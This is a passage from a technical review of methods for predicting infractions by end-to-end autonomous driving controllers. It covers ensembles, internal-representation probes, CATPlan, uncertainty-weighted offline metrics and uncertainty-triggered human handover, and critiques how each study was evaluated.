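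The evidence is thin, though. The result appears in a graph, and the text gives no recall or false-positive rate. Each method was evaluated on its own 50 crashes, so the methods differ in controller as well as signal. CARNOVEL also has the same weakness as the snow and fog tests of steering networks. Its roads are unfamiliar by design, so a signal that only detected unfamiliar roads would be high before nearly every crash, but just as high on the roundabouts that the car drove safely.

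The ensemble did help the car drive. One version of the planner scores each plan by the lowest rating it gets from any network in the ensemble, then picks the plan with the highest score. It completed 42% of roundabout runs, compared with 20% for the single-network planner, and 87.5% of runs on hills, compared with 70%. In another variant, an expert supplied the correct plan whenever the variance crossed a threshold, and the planner learned from it. The success rate rose with the number of these demonstrations. But Filos and colleagues describe no comparison with demonstrations given at random moments, so the demonstrations may have helped regardless of their timing.

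### An early crash predictor

In *An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2021), Nair, Shafaei and colleagues trained a network on crashes. It takes camera images and the controller's proposed action, and predicts whether the action will lead to a crash in the next state. They trained it on 18,000 CARLA images and tested it on 9,000 from other towns, a third of them unsafe.

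A predictor that used the last ten frames caught 74% of unsafe cases with 87% precision. A single-frame predictor caught 57%, presumably because one image does not show how anything is moving. In a separate test, rain, which was not in the training data, cut the ten-frame predictor's recall from 75% to 45%. Nair and colleagues also applied Monte Carlo dropout to the single-frame predictor, and its uncertainty was only about 30% higher in the rain. A trained predictor, like a controller, can therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions. Predicting only the next state also leaves very little time to react.

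### Reading a warning from inside the controller

Liang and colleagues predict failures two seconds ahead, which is a more useful horizon, and test the larger controllers UniAD (2023), VAD (2023) and DriveTransformer (2025). Their failure predictor is the Structured Representation Probe, the small model introduced earlier that takes a controller's internal representations as input.

All three controllers keep their internal picture of the scene as lists of vectors. Liang and colleagues sort these into three sources:

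- *Actor* vectors represent other vehicles and pedestrians.
- *Ego* vectors represent the car's own motion and intended manoeuvre.
- *Map* vectors represent lanes, junctions and stop lines.

The probe learns one set of weights for each source. For a vector $x$ from source $s$, it computes a risk value $\ell = w_s\cdot x + b_s$, after putting the vectors on a common scale. It then combines the values of all $N$ vectors:

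$$g=\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\ell_n}\right),\qquad r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The final score $r$ lies between 0 and 1. The exponentials give a dangerous element more weight than a plain average would. If one of a scene's 50 vectors is at +4 and the rest are at −4, a plain average would give a score of 0.02, the maximum would give 0.98, and this formula gives 0.53. Adding 50 more vectors at −4 lowers the score to 0.36, so the same dangerous element counts for less in a crowded scene.

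This formula helped only slightly, raising PR-AUC on DriveTransformer from 0.251 with plain averaging to 0.261. Extra training labels helped more, as PR-AUC without them was 0.224. Besides the general label for an upcoming infraction, Liang and colleagues added separate labels for collisions with moving road users, collisions with static objects, and rule violations. These separate labels are used only to train the weights, and a single general score triggers the alarm during driving.

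Each of the three controllers needs its own probe because they have different internal vectors and fail in different places. All the probes use the split of Bench2Drive routes described earlier (132 for training, 44 each for validation and testing). They have between 800 and 2,300 parameters and add at most 2.7% to the controller's computing time, compared with 400% for an ensemble of five controllers.

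### Comparison with three other monitors

Liang and colleagues adapted the three baselines from earlier work. *Temporal consistency* measures how much the controller's plans and commands have changed over recent frames. *Task-aware risk* samples alternative arrangements of nearby traffic and checks how they would affect the current plan. *Task-relevant failure detection* compares the plan's cost if other road users move as predicted with its cost if they don't.

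The table gives results on the test routes with a two-second window. Event recall and penalised lead time are measured at a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Controller | Monitor | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Event recall | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.127 | 51% | 0.63 s |
| | Task-aware risk | 0.570 | 0.088 | 43% | 0.53 s |
| | Task-relevant failure detection | 0.496 | 0.080 | 32% | 0.34 s |
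| | Probe | 0.833 | 0.261 | 50% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.167 | 57% | 0.77 s |
| | Task-aware risk | 0.506 | 0.070 | 34% | 0.46 s |
| | Task-relevant failure detection | 0.520 | 0.090 | 49% | 0.65 s |
| | Probe | 0.868 | 0.339 | 73% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.131 | 72% | 1.16 s |
| | Task-aware risk | 0.677 | 0.055 | 74% | 0.87 s |
| | Task-relevant failure detection | 0.639 | 0.060 | 67% | 0.85 s |
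| | Probe | 0.853 | 0.320 | 71% | 1.23 s |

The probe ranks frames best for all three controllers, but its lead in event recall is much less consistent. Event recall can also be misleading because it includes the chance hits described earlier. Three of the baseline results have a ROC-AUC between 0.49 and 0.52, which is close to guessing, yet their event recall is 32%, 34% and 49%. The probe's 50% recall on DriveTransformer is therefore less impressive than it looks. On UniAD, the probe's 73% is well above the recall of both near-random monitors.

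Event recall can be misleading, as the results for VAD show. Task-aware risk caught the most infractions (74%) but flagged only 11% of the frames inside the warning windows, which is about four frames out of 40, or a fifth of a second in total. The probe had slightly lower event recall but flagged 56% of those frames, and its longer alarms could be much more useful to a driver or a braking system.

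Precision was moderate even on these accident-prone routes. The PR-AUC of the near-random monitors suggests that about 7% or 8% of frames preceded an infraction on DriveTransformer and UniAD. That share and the probe's hit rates imply that between a third and two fifths of the frames it flagged preceded an infraction. If only 1% of all frames preceded an infraction, precision would fall to between 6% and 8%.

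The lead times are short but could be useful, much more so for automatic braking than for a handover to the driver. For the infractions the probe detected, its first alarm came roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 8 metres per second covers about 11 metres in 1.4 seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 5 metres to stop if it brakes immediately, and about 13 if a human driver takes a second to react.

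These results don't show that a trained predictor beats a good uncertainty signal, because the baselines include neither Monte Carlo dropout nor a deep ensemble. The closest baseline is temporal consistency, which measures wavering over time instead of disagreement between networks. It did fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.72 to 0.81, and came close to the probe on VAD. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe learned from infractions on 132 routes, whereas temporal consistency summarises changes in the outputs. A fairer test would train the same kind of small predictor on ensemble disagreement, though training several copies of UniAD would take a lot of compute.

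### Results by type of infraction

Liang and colleagues also scored each of the three specialised outputs against its own type of infraction. The ROC-AUC was between 0.80 and 0.85 for all three. The table shows event recall, with lead time in brackets.

| Controller | Collisions with moving road users | Collisions with static objects | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55% (0.8 s) | 68% (1.2 s) | 86% (1.3 s) |
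| UniAD | 61% (1.0 s) | 75% (1.2 s) | 50% (0.9 s) |
| VAD | 61% (1.2 s) | 87% (1.4 s) | 86% (1.7 s) |

Collisions with moving road users were harder to predict than collisions with static objects for every controller, perhaps because some of the collisions with moving road users depend on another driver's sudden move. The 44 test routes are split three ways, so some of these percentages must be based on very few infractions, and the 50% for UniAD's rule violations may be unreliable.

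The good results for rule violations are interesting because a controller may commit these infractions without hesitating. But this group also includes route deviations, which CARLA logs late, so an alarm inside the window may be a response to a wrong turn that has already happened. Separate results for red lights, stop signs and route deviations would show how much this affects the results for the group.

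The ego vectors carried much of the information. When Liang and colleagues trained a probe for DriveTransformer without them, event recall fell from 50% to 31%. A probe with only the ego vectors had almost the same event recall and lead time as the full one, although its ROC-AUC was lower, at 0.80. The controller's planning state may contain early signs of a mistake. But a probe could also do fairly well just by reading the car's speed, because a stationary car cannot run a red light and a fast one has less time to stop. None of the three baselines uses speed alone, and adding one that does would be easy and informative.

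### New routes and fixed thresholds

Liang and colleagues also tested the probes on the newer set of 220 Bench2Drive routes and on the 20 validation routes of Leaderboard 2.0. They did not retrain anything, and they kept the thresholds they had set on the original validation routes.

| New routes | Controller | ROC-AUC | False-positive rate | Event recall | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | DriveTransformer | 0.81 | 6.4% | 72% | 1.2 s |
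| | UniAD | 0.86 | 5.5% | 72% | 1.2 s |
| | VAD | 0.92 | 2.7% | 69% | 1.1 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | DriveTransformer | 0.77 | 2.9% | 68% | 1.1 s |
| | UniAD | 0.83 | 5.6% | 50% | 0.7 s |
| | VAD | 0.88 | 2.8% | 65% | 1.2 s |

These are probably the study's most convincing results. The probes kept most of their ability to rank frames, which suggests they had not just memorised the training routes. Event recall on the Leaderboard routes is less certain. The percentages would fit 13 of 19 infractions detected, 9 of 18 and 11 of 17. With 18 infractions, the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way.

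The tests are less informative about better controllers. *DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists DriveTransformer's pass rate on Bench2Drive as 35%, and UniAD and VAD pass about 15%. Controllers that fail this often may make crude mistakes that are easy to recognise, while a better planner's rarer infractions are probably more unusual.

### An uncertainty monitor on SparseDriveV2

Some recent controllers compute an uncertainty signal that nobody has tested as a predictor of infractions. DriveMind, for example, keeps four written interpretations of the scene, such as "the cyclist is about to cross", and adjusts their weights as new images arrive. The entropy of the weights measures how uncertain the system is. Shi and colleagues plot it in four scenarios, where it generally falls as the situation becomes clearer, but they do not report whether it was higher before infractions. The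 weights raised the pass rate from 41% to 54%, but this does not show that their entropy predicts infractions.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) contains a more direct test. The paper is mainly about a system that checks and corrects the plans of a controller, SparseDriveV2, and it compares this system with alternatives that include an uncertainty monitor. The monitor takes the controller's 32 highest-scoring candidate paths and averages the entropy of their scores, scaled so that 1 is the maximum, with a measure of how close the top two scores are. If the result stays above about 0.92 for three consecutive updates (0.15 seconds), the monitor signals the car to slow down and eventually to stop. The threshold came from 40 Fail2Drive routes, and the test used the other 160.

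With the monitor, the car passed fewer routes:

| Routes | SparseDriveV2 alone | With the uncertainty monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary routes | 60 passed | 48 passed |
| 80 unusual routes | 42 passed | 26 passed |

The uncertainty signal only partly explains the lower pass rate. The average driving score barely changed, which suggests that the monitor prevented some collisions but left some cars stopped before the end of their routes. A simple rule that brakes when another vehicle is too close also reduced the average pass rate, from 64% to 56%, while the uncertainty monitor reduced it to 46%. The software also slowed the car on request only when the slower plan scored better on a separate safety measure. *AutoAgent0* reports route outcomes but not recall or false alarms, so it does not show how well the signal predicted infractions.

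Two detailed cases show missed warnings. In one, animals crossed the road and the monitor never triggered. In the other, the car hit a pedestrian standing in the lane. The uncertainty had briefly crossed the threshold, but it did not stay there for the three updates needed to trigger a warning. Because these cases were chosen as illustrations, they cannot establish a miss rate.

The design of the signal may explain some of this. Suppose the scores are split evenly between two candidates, one that brakes and one that drives on. The scaled entropy is then ln 2 / ln 32, or 0.2. Even if a tie between the top two counts as the maximum of 1, the average of the two values is only 0.6, well below the threshold of 0.92. To reach the threshold, the scores would have to be spread about as widely as an even split over 19 candidates. SparseDriveV2 chooses from a very large set of similar paths, so many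 of its 32 top-scoring candidates are probably near-copies. The signal would then exceed the threshold when the scores are spread over nearly identical plans, but not when they are split between two opposite ones. Grouping similar paths before calculating the entropy would better test whether uncertainty predicts infractions.

Wintel and colleagues instead use the spread of planned speeds, which avoids this problem. Their test of it as a braking rule belongs with the other tests of intervention. Neither study compares the uncertainty of a deep ensemble of a current controller with the controller's infractions, and that experiment still seems to be missing for urban driving.

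### Hazards that a controller detects but does not brake for

Some failures may give no uncertainty signal. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. For each scene they sampled six planned paths and checked whether the car would touch the obstacle.

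It would have done so in 58.1% of the planned paths at six sites and 65.0% at six others. These were single plans, and a car that keeps replanning might still have stopped. Cercola and colleagues therefore ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. In 24 scenes, they placed a vehicle in the lane 40 metres ahead. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. Gentle braking at the relevant moments would have been enough to avoid the vehicle.

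A second test stopped a car that was already driving ahead in the recording. The model had to brake to avoid the car in 24 scenes, and it hit the car in 13 of them. It slowed down by about 2 metres per second, but not enough.

A linear readout of the model's visual representation could tell scenes with an obstacle from empty ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Yet every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away still led to contact. The plan mostly followed the car's recent speed, and removing the speed history changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. The model's written reasoning also had little influence on the plan. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of written explanations in favour of stopping from 10% to 99%, but changed the planned distance by less than half a metre.

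Cercola and colleagues report no measure of the model's confidence or uncertainty, so their study cannot show that the model was confident when it made these mistakes. The 58% contact rate could mean that all six paths hit the obstacle in some scenes and none did in others, in which case their spread could be small before a collision. It could also mean that each scene had some paths that hit and some that stopped, which would produce a clear signal. The six samples already exist, so comparing their spread with the outcomes would take little extra work. If the plans mostly continue at the current speed, the first pattern seems more likely, and temporal consistency would probably miss the danger as well.

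The high AUC is encouraging for trained predictors because it shows that the information needed for a warning can be present even when the plan does not reflect it. Similarly, Marques and colleagues found that a model's internal state was a far better source of warnings than its stated confidence. Their collision monitor uses a linear readout of the internal state of a general model for images and text. When they replaced the readout with the model's probability for the answer "unsafe", the calibrated monitor still caught 99% of collision paths, but it also flagged at least 96% of safe paths.

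However, such readouts may stop working when the images look different. Cercola and colleagues applied a readout they had trained in CARLA to AlpaSim's images, and it could no longer separate scenes with a hazard from those without. Retraining it on the new images restored much of its ability to detect vehicles and estimate their distance. But it still had trouble telling a stopped car blocking the lane from a car driving normally ahead, which is the distinction that matters most for a collision warning.

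## Predictions from recorded driving data

Recorded drives contain real images and real traffic, which CARLA lacks. But tests on them are open loop, meaning the controller's outputs don't move the car. Researchers therefore need a substitute for infractions, and their results depend heavily on which one they choose.

Recordings can help a warning system predict which moments are dangerous for a particular controller, and help a developer choosing between controllers predict which will drive worst. A measure can be useful for one of these predictions and useless for the other. For example, if one controller's uncertainty is twice another's at every moment, the difference may identify the worse controller, but it doesn't help predict when that controller will crash.

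### Departures from the human driver

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used disagreement with the human driver as an early substitute for infractions. They trained a network to predict steering-wheel angle and speed from front-camera video and the car's recent motion. They counted a failure when the network's output differed from the human's by more than 5 degrees or 2 km/h under their strictest definition, and by more than 10 degrees or 5 km/h under their loosest. A second network of nearly the same design learned to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

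They divided about 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts, one to train the driving network, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. A network makes unusually small errors on its own training data, so a predictor trained on the same data would learn a misleading pattern of failures.

Hecker and colleagues then calculated how many failures a human would prevent by taking over when the predicted risk was highest. Handovers timed by the predictor prevented more failures than handovers at regular intervals or those timed by Monte Carlo dropout. With the human driving a quarter of the time, the safety gain over regular handovers was 19% under the strictest definition of failure and 154% under the loosest. The paper gives no formula for this gain. If 154% means that regular handovers left about 2.5 times as many failures as the predictor's, the predictor's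 handovers prevented roughly 70% of all failures under the loosest definition.

But many of these failures were probably harmless. The driving network had no route information, so it could not reliably predict whether the human would turn at a junction. Going straight on when the human turned left counted as a failure, and Hecker and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why failures clustered at intersections. A failure predictor could do well just by recognising junctions. This also makes the comparison with dropout less informative, because uncertainty about the human's destination is aleatoric and dropout mainly measures epistemic uncertainty.

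A model's plans can even be closer to the human's path when the car crashes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) measured this distance for a driving model called VaVAM in closed-loop simulation. The median was 1.2 metres in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in episodes that the car completed, perhaps because avoiding an obstacle often means leaving the human's path.

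### CATPlan and planned collisions

CATPlan, a trained failure predictor from 2025, uses a substitute that is closer to a real infraction. It monitors UniAD and VAD on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded city drives. Both planners have a *collision loss*, a penalty for planned paths that come within a set safety distance of another road user. The recording shows where the other road users went, so the penalty is easy to calculate afterwards. CATPlan has to predict it without seeing the future:

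1. Run the planner on each recorded moment and save its internal vector for its own plan, its vectors for the motion of the road users it has detected, and the collision loss.
2. Compare the plan vector with each road-user vector and combine them, giving more weight to road users that matter for this plan (a standard operation called cross-attention).
3. Convert the result into a probability that the collision loss is above zero.

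The probe by Liang and colleagues assigns a risk value to each road user separately, whereas CATPlan can learn how a particular plan relates to a particular road user. CATPlan is still a small network, and a single cross-attention layer worked better than two or three.

Its developers compared it with two alternatives. The first is an uncertainty baseline that estimates the chance of a collision from the planner's own forecasts of where other road users might go, treating the possible paths and their probabilities as a mixture of bell curves. The second is a simple network that takes only the plan vector as input. All figures in the table are percentages.

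| Planner | Monitor | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Precision when catching half the collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Forecast uncertainty | 56.3 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| | Plan vector only | 80.4 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| | CATPlan | 80.3 | 36.7 | 31.3 |
| VAD | Forecast uncertainty | 61.2 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| | Plan vector only | 78.8 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| | CATPlan | 92.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |

CATPlan did best on VAD, where it caught half of the collisions with a precision of 45.6%. Only about 6% of VAD's plans in the test were collisions, so this precision is more than seven times what random guessing would achieve. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 4%. At that rate, if only one plan in a thousand were a collision, about one alarm in 80 would be correct.

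The forecast uncertainty was barely better than guessing. The CATPlan paper suggests that the forecasts were often in the wrong place and their probabilities poorly calibrated. This is evidence only against using the planner's uncertainty about what other people will do. The comparison includes neither Monte Carlo dropout nor a deep ensemble, so it does not show how well the planner's uncertainty about its own plan would have worked.

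The developers also seem to have chosen one training setting by its score on the test data, but the effect is small. The setting that did best on their validation data would have given a PR-AUC of 35.6% for UniAD instead of 36.7%.

### What a collision means in a recording

In the nuScenes results, a "collision" is a planned path that crosses, or comes too close to, another road user's recorded position. No actual crash occurs. On a real road, some of these collisions would not happen, because the planner would produce a new plan a fraction of a second later and the other driver might brake. The results also omit collisions that could happen when a plan that is safe now leads to a bad position later.

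The label also depends on which parts of the system are running. UniAD normally adjusts its plan in a final optimisation step. CATPlan runs UniAD without this step, and therefore counts more collisions than UniAD's published collision rate suggests.

Footage of real crashes usually involves human drivers. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, trained a detector on dashcam videos with written descriptions. On 1,000 other dashcam clips, half of them with a collision, its ROC-AUC was 0.77. The detector gives one score to a whole clip, so some of this performance may come from recognising a crash already under way. It also scores the scene rather than a controller's plan, and a scene that went badly for a human may be easy for a particular controller, or vice versa.

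### Differences between video sequences

CATPlan was much less accurate on new drives. For UniAD, CATPlan's PR-AUC was about 66% on held-out nuScenes training data, but only 37% on the test data, which come from different video sequences. In a separate simulation experiment, its developers got nearly perfect results when training and test examples came from the same sequence, even if the scenario type differed. CATPlan had apparently learned a lot about particular streets and drives.

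When plotted, UniAD's plan vectors form three clusters, which roughly correspond to turning left, turning right and going straight. The straight-ahead cluster has a gap in the training data, and test examples that fell into this gap tended to produce false alarms.

A second possible cause is that CATPlan learned from moments that UniAD and VAD had seen in their own training, but was tested on moments that were new to them. Hecker and colleagues had avoided this by dividing their data in three. The share of collisions was almost the same in CATPlan's training and test data (7.7% and 8.0% for UniAD), so the planner was not simply making fewer mistakes on familiar data. But its internal vectors could still differ between familiar and new images. Training the planner and CATPlan on separate drives would show how much this matters.

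The simulation results come from NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator built from recorded scenes, in which another road user is on a collision course with the car. CATPlan predicted half of the collisions with a precision of 67.5%, which is higher than on nuScenes. But the results are weaker than they first appear, because nearly 46% of the test cases were collisions, so random guessing would give a precision of about 46%. The ROC-AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the forecast uncertainty.

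CATPlan also cannot account for road users that the planner fails to detect. If the planner misses a bus, for example, CATPlan has no vector for it. Its developers show a case with UniAD in which CATPlan missed a collision for this reason. The problem may be less serious for newer planners. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined NeuroNCAP collisions by two newer planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, and found that the planner had detected the other road user in about 96% of cases. A monitor that reads these planners' internal vectors would therefore usually have the dangerous road user among its inputs.

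### Risk signals from image regions

A different kind of predictor transferred better to new drives. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of the camera images a plan depends on by covering up regions and recording how far the planned path moved. A region scores highly if hiding it changes the plan a lot and showing only that region and other important ones changes the plan little.

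They reduced the resulting map to three numbers, which measure how concentrated the important regions are across all six cameras, how concentrated they are within each image, and how unevenly they are divided between cameras. They reasoned that a plan is fragile if it relies on one small part of the scene. A simple statistical model then converted the three numbers into a risk of collision, again meaning a planned path that overlaps a recorded road user.

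On nuScenes scenes not used to fit the statistical model, its ROC-AUC was 0.76 for the planner BridgeAD and 0.78 for both UniAD and GenAD. A model using the number and arrangement of visible objects got only 0.55 to 0.61, so the three numbers used as predictors reflect more than how busy the street is. UniAD's result is close to CATPlan's 0.80, although the two studies define a collision differently and train on different scenes.

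The model scored almost the same on new scenes as on the scenes used to fit it. One likely reason is that a model with three inputs has little capacity to memorise particular streets. Yang and colleagues also avoided the problem of familiar images by fitting it to scenes outside the planners' training data.

The method is far too slow to use in a moving car because it has to run the planner many times on altered images. It took about three minutes per moment for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD. Yang and colleagues did not compare it with an uncertainty signal, so it is unclear whether running several copies of the planner would have given the same information with much less computation.

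### Uncertainty-weighted error

Developers also use recordings to choose between controllers before letting any of them drive. They often compare average errors, but *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-Based Driving Models* showed in 2018 that two models with the same average error can drive very differently. One reason is that most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model can have a low average error and still fail in the few frames that matter.

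Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, try to give the important frames more weight. They assume that these are the frames where the model is uncertain, and define the *uncertainty-weighted error* as

$$\text{UWE}=\sum_{t}\beta_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t(a_i,\hat a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the human or expert's action in frame $i$ and $\hat a_i$ is the model's. Each $L_t$ is a type of error, and absolute and squared error together were enough. The uncertainty $u_i$ is the variance across several passes with Monte Carlo dropout. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much the uncertainty contributes, and each $\beta_t$ does the same for one type of error.

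Suppose nine frames have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one has an uncertainty of 1. Let $\gamma=1$ and count only absolute error. Model A has an error of 0.2 in every frame. Model B has an error of 0.1 in the nine low-uncertainty frames and 1.1 in the high-uncertainty frame. Both have an average error of 0.2, but the weighted error is 0.038 for model A and 0.119 for model B.

When each model supplies its own uncertainty to the formula, a model that makes the same mistake in every pass has a variance of zero, so the mistake adds nothing to its score. A model with confident mistakes would therefore score well, even though these mistakes are the main worry for warning systems.

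### The test on 82 variants

Aich and colleagues tested the measure on variants of TransFuser, a CARLA controller that combines camera images and lidar. They trained it with 11 image-processing networks, with and without lidar, and saved copies at several stages of training. They made further variants by switching off 10% to 30% of the units while the car was driving. They evaluated the resulting 82 variants on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres.

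| Measure | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Steering error after sorting actions into three classes | 0.22 |
| Steering error relative to the expert's steering | 0.56 |
| Best earlier measure | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, dropout | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, ensemble | 0.80 |

The paper does not state the 0.61 directly, but it reports that 0.69 is 0.08 higher than earlier measures achieved. The share of variation explained rises from about 37% to 48%, and to 64% with the ensemble. Ensembles also beat dropout in the crash tests of steering networks.

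Aich and colleagues also used one model's uncertainties for all the others. The correlation was 0.67 with uncertainties from a model trained for 10 rounds and 0.73 with those from one trained for 40, about the same as when each variant used its own. So the benefit seems to come mostly from identifying frames that are hard for this type of controller in general, and to depend little on each model's own uncertainty. This helps when choosing between models, because with shared weights a model's confidence no longer reduces the weight given to its mistakes. But it makes the study weaker evidence that a controller's uncertainty can predict that controller's infractions.

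### Fitted weights and deliberately damaged models

The paper calls the weights $\beta_t$ "optimized", but it does not say which data they were optimised on or mention any models held out for testing. If the weights were chosen to maximise the correlation across the same 82 variants, the reported correlation of 0.69 is too high. The bias is probably modest, because with two types of error, only the ratio of their weights and $\gamma$ affect the correlation.

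The number of variants is a bigger concern. The variants come from at most 22 training runs, and those from the same run are likely to drive similarly. Even with 82 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.69 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.56 to 0.79. Fitting the weights on some image-processing networks and testing them on others would deal with both problems.

Switching off network units while the car is driving also deliberately produces worse models. These variants should have larger errors on the recordings and lower driving scores, so including them will tend to raise the correlation for any reasonable measure. Suppose half of the models are damaged, and the damage shifts both the error and the driving score by three standard deviations. The overall correlation would then be 0.69 even if the measure could not rank the models within either half.

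This is an extreme example, and the undamaged variants surely differ in quality too. But the paper gives no correlation for them alone, so readers can't tell how well the measure would rank competently trained models, which are what developers usually have to choose between. The comparison between measures is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because all the measures were tested on the same mixture of variants. The test with shared uncertainties also rules out the possibility that damaged models score badly only because the damage inflates their own variance.

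### Tests with small vehicles

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with two small physical vehicles and simpler camera-only networks. These tests weighted the absolute error in steering and throttle by uncertainty and did not combine different types of error, so fitted values of $\beta_t$ cannot explain the results.

In the first test, a small indoor robot drove short routes on a level floor under constant lighting, past traffic lights and mechanical toys that crossed its path. The uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with all five measures of driving quality. In the second test, a large radio-controlled car drove a longer route on an uneven pedestrian plaza, with five turns and three people crossing. There, the weighted error tracked the success rate best, but the unweighted action error tracked the driving score better.

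Aich and colleagues attribute this to greater variation between recorded and live driving outdoors. It could also be due to chance, since the paper does not report how many models were used in these tests. The abstract's claim of "even greater gains" in real-world settings fits the indoor test much better than the outdoor one.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Other comparisons between recordings and live driving give mixed results, depending mostly on what the open-loop score measures. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score in CARLA, but the figures in their table give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is statistically distinguishable from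 zero.

*NAVSIM*, a benchmark from 2024, checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, rather than scoring its distance from the human path. The other road users move as they did in the recording. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and the Bench2Drive driving score.

For predicting infractions, the parts of the NAVSIM score matter more than the total. Progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while the correlation for avoiding collisions was only 0.45. All eight planners avoided collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of NAVSIM scenes, so their collision scores do little to distinguish them. SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, although by their own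 description, their version of the driving score omits those penalties.

Open-loop scores seem to work better for comparing similar models. Wang and colleagues cite a study from the robotaxi company Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as models of one design got more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold for other designs. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, the model with the highest path error also drove worst, but VAD had the lowest path error while UniAD drove best. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of a single controller, so the correlation they found may not hold for other designs either.

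Recordings also leave out the compounding errors that uncertainty should be best at detecting, because the human driver corrects the car's position before the next frame. Open-loop tests therefore miss lane departures and could underestimate how well an uncertainty signal warns of them. They also cannot measure lead time, because there is no infraction to measure it from.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) offers a partial remedy by generating extra images for positions, headings and speeds near the recorded ones. It gives more weight to the states that the car would probably have reached. This tests, without a full simulation, whether a planner can recover from an error. The resulting scores explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. Nobody seems to have used these images to test a warning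 signal, though they would show whether uncertainty rises as the car moves away from the human driver's path.

Recordings are better suited to measuring how often a monitor raises an alarm. Hours of ordinary driving on real roads, with dirty lenses and low sun, can show whether it would do so once an hour or once a minute. This measurement needs only a threshold fixed in advance, not infractions or reactions from other drivers. The studies of recorded driving described here report precision or ROC-AUC, and none reports false alarms per hour.

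## Tests in which the car or driver acts on the warning

A warning can predict infractions well without preventing them, because it may come too late or the response to it may cause new problems. Measuring whether it prevents infractions requires closed-loop tests that compare runs in which the car or a driver responds to the warning with runs in which neither does. Few researchers have run such tests with uncertainty signals, and the effects on infractions were mostly small or hard to separate from other causes.

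### Handing control to a human

Cui and colleagues also used their uncertainty score to decide when a human should drive. In their 2019 experiment, twelve people drove in CARLA with a steering wheel. The software added up the uncertainty over a short window and gave the human control whenever the total crossed a threshold. The team did this to collect better training data, and then retrained the network on the human's actions.

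They compared this method with two other ways of collecting data. In one, control switched at random between the human and the network, which drove 40% of the time. In the other, the human drove while the software disturbed the steering with random noise. Each method produced two hours of driving. The retrained networks then drove through a set of junctions in the town used for data collection and in a new town.

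| Added data | Infraction rate during collection | Success, same town | Success, new town | Km per infraction, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 24% | 0.56 |
| Random switching | 20.1% | 58% | 44% | 0.47 |
| Injected noise | 19.5% | 73% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty switching | 13.8% | 74% | 61% | 0.63 |

The infraction rate was about a third lower with uncertainty switching than with random switching, but this may be because the network drove less, not because the handovers were better timed. The paper does not report how much of the time the network drove under uncertainty switching. If infractions were proportional to that time, cutting the network's share from 40% to 28% would produce the same fall. Cui and colleagues argue that human effort was about equal because the participants ranked no condition as significantly easier. But a test with twelve people could miss a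 large difference, and rankings of ease don't measure how long the participants were in control. A fairer comparison would have used random handovers that gave the human the same total time in control as uncertainty switching did.

The retrained network outperformed the noise method by 10 percentage points in the new town but by only one in the familiar town. Some of this advantage may come from practice at turning. The uncertainty score is much higher in turns, so uncertainty switching probably collected more human driving at junctions, which the benchmark tested.

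A handover also has to come early enough to prevent a collision. In a CARLA test for *RoG-DAgger* (2026), about 30% of the sampled moments before a collision remained collision-prone even when the car followed the plan of the expert program PDM-Lite. The paper later gives the expert more options, so a different manoeuvre might have avoided some of these collisions.

### Braking when the planned speeds vary

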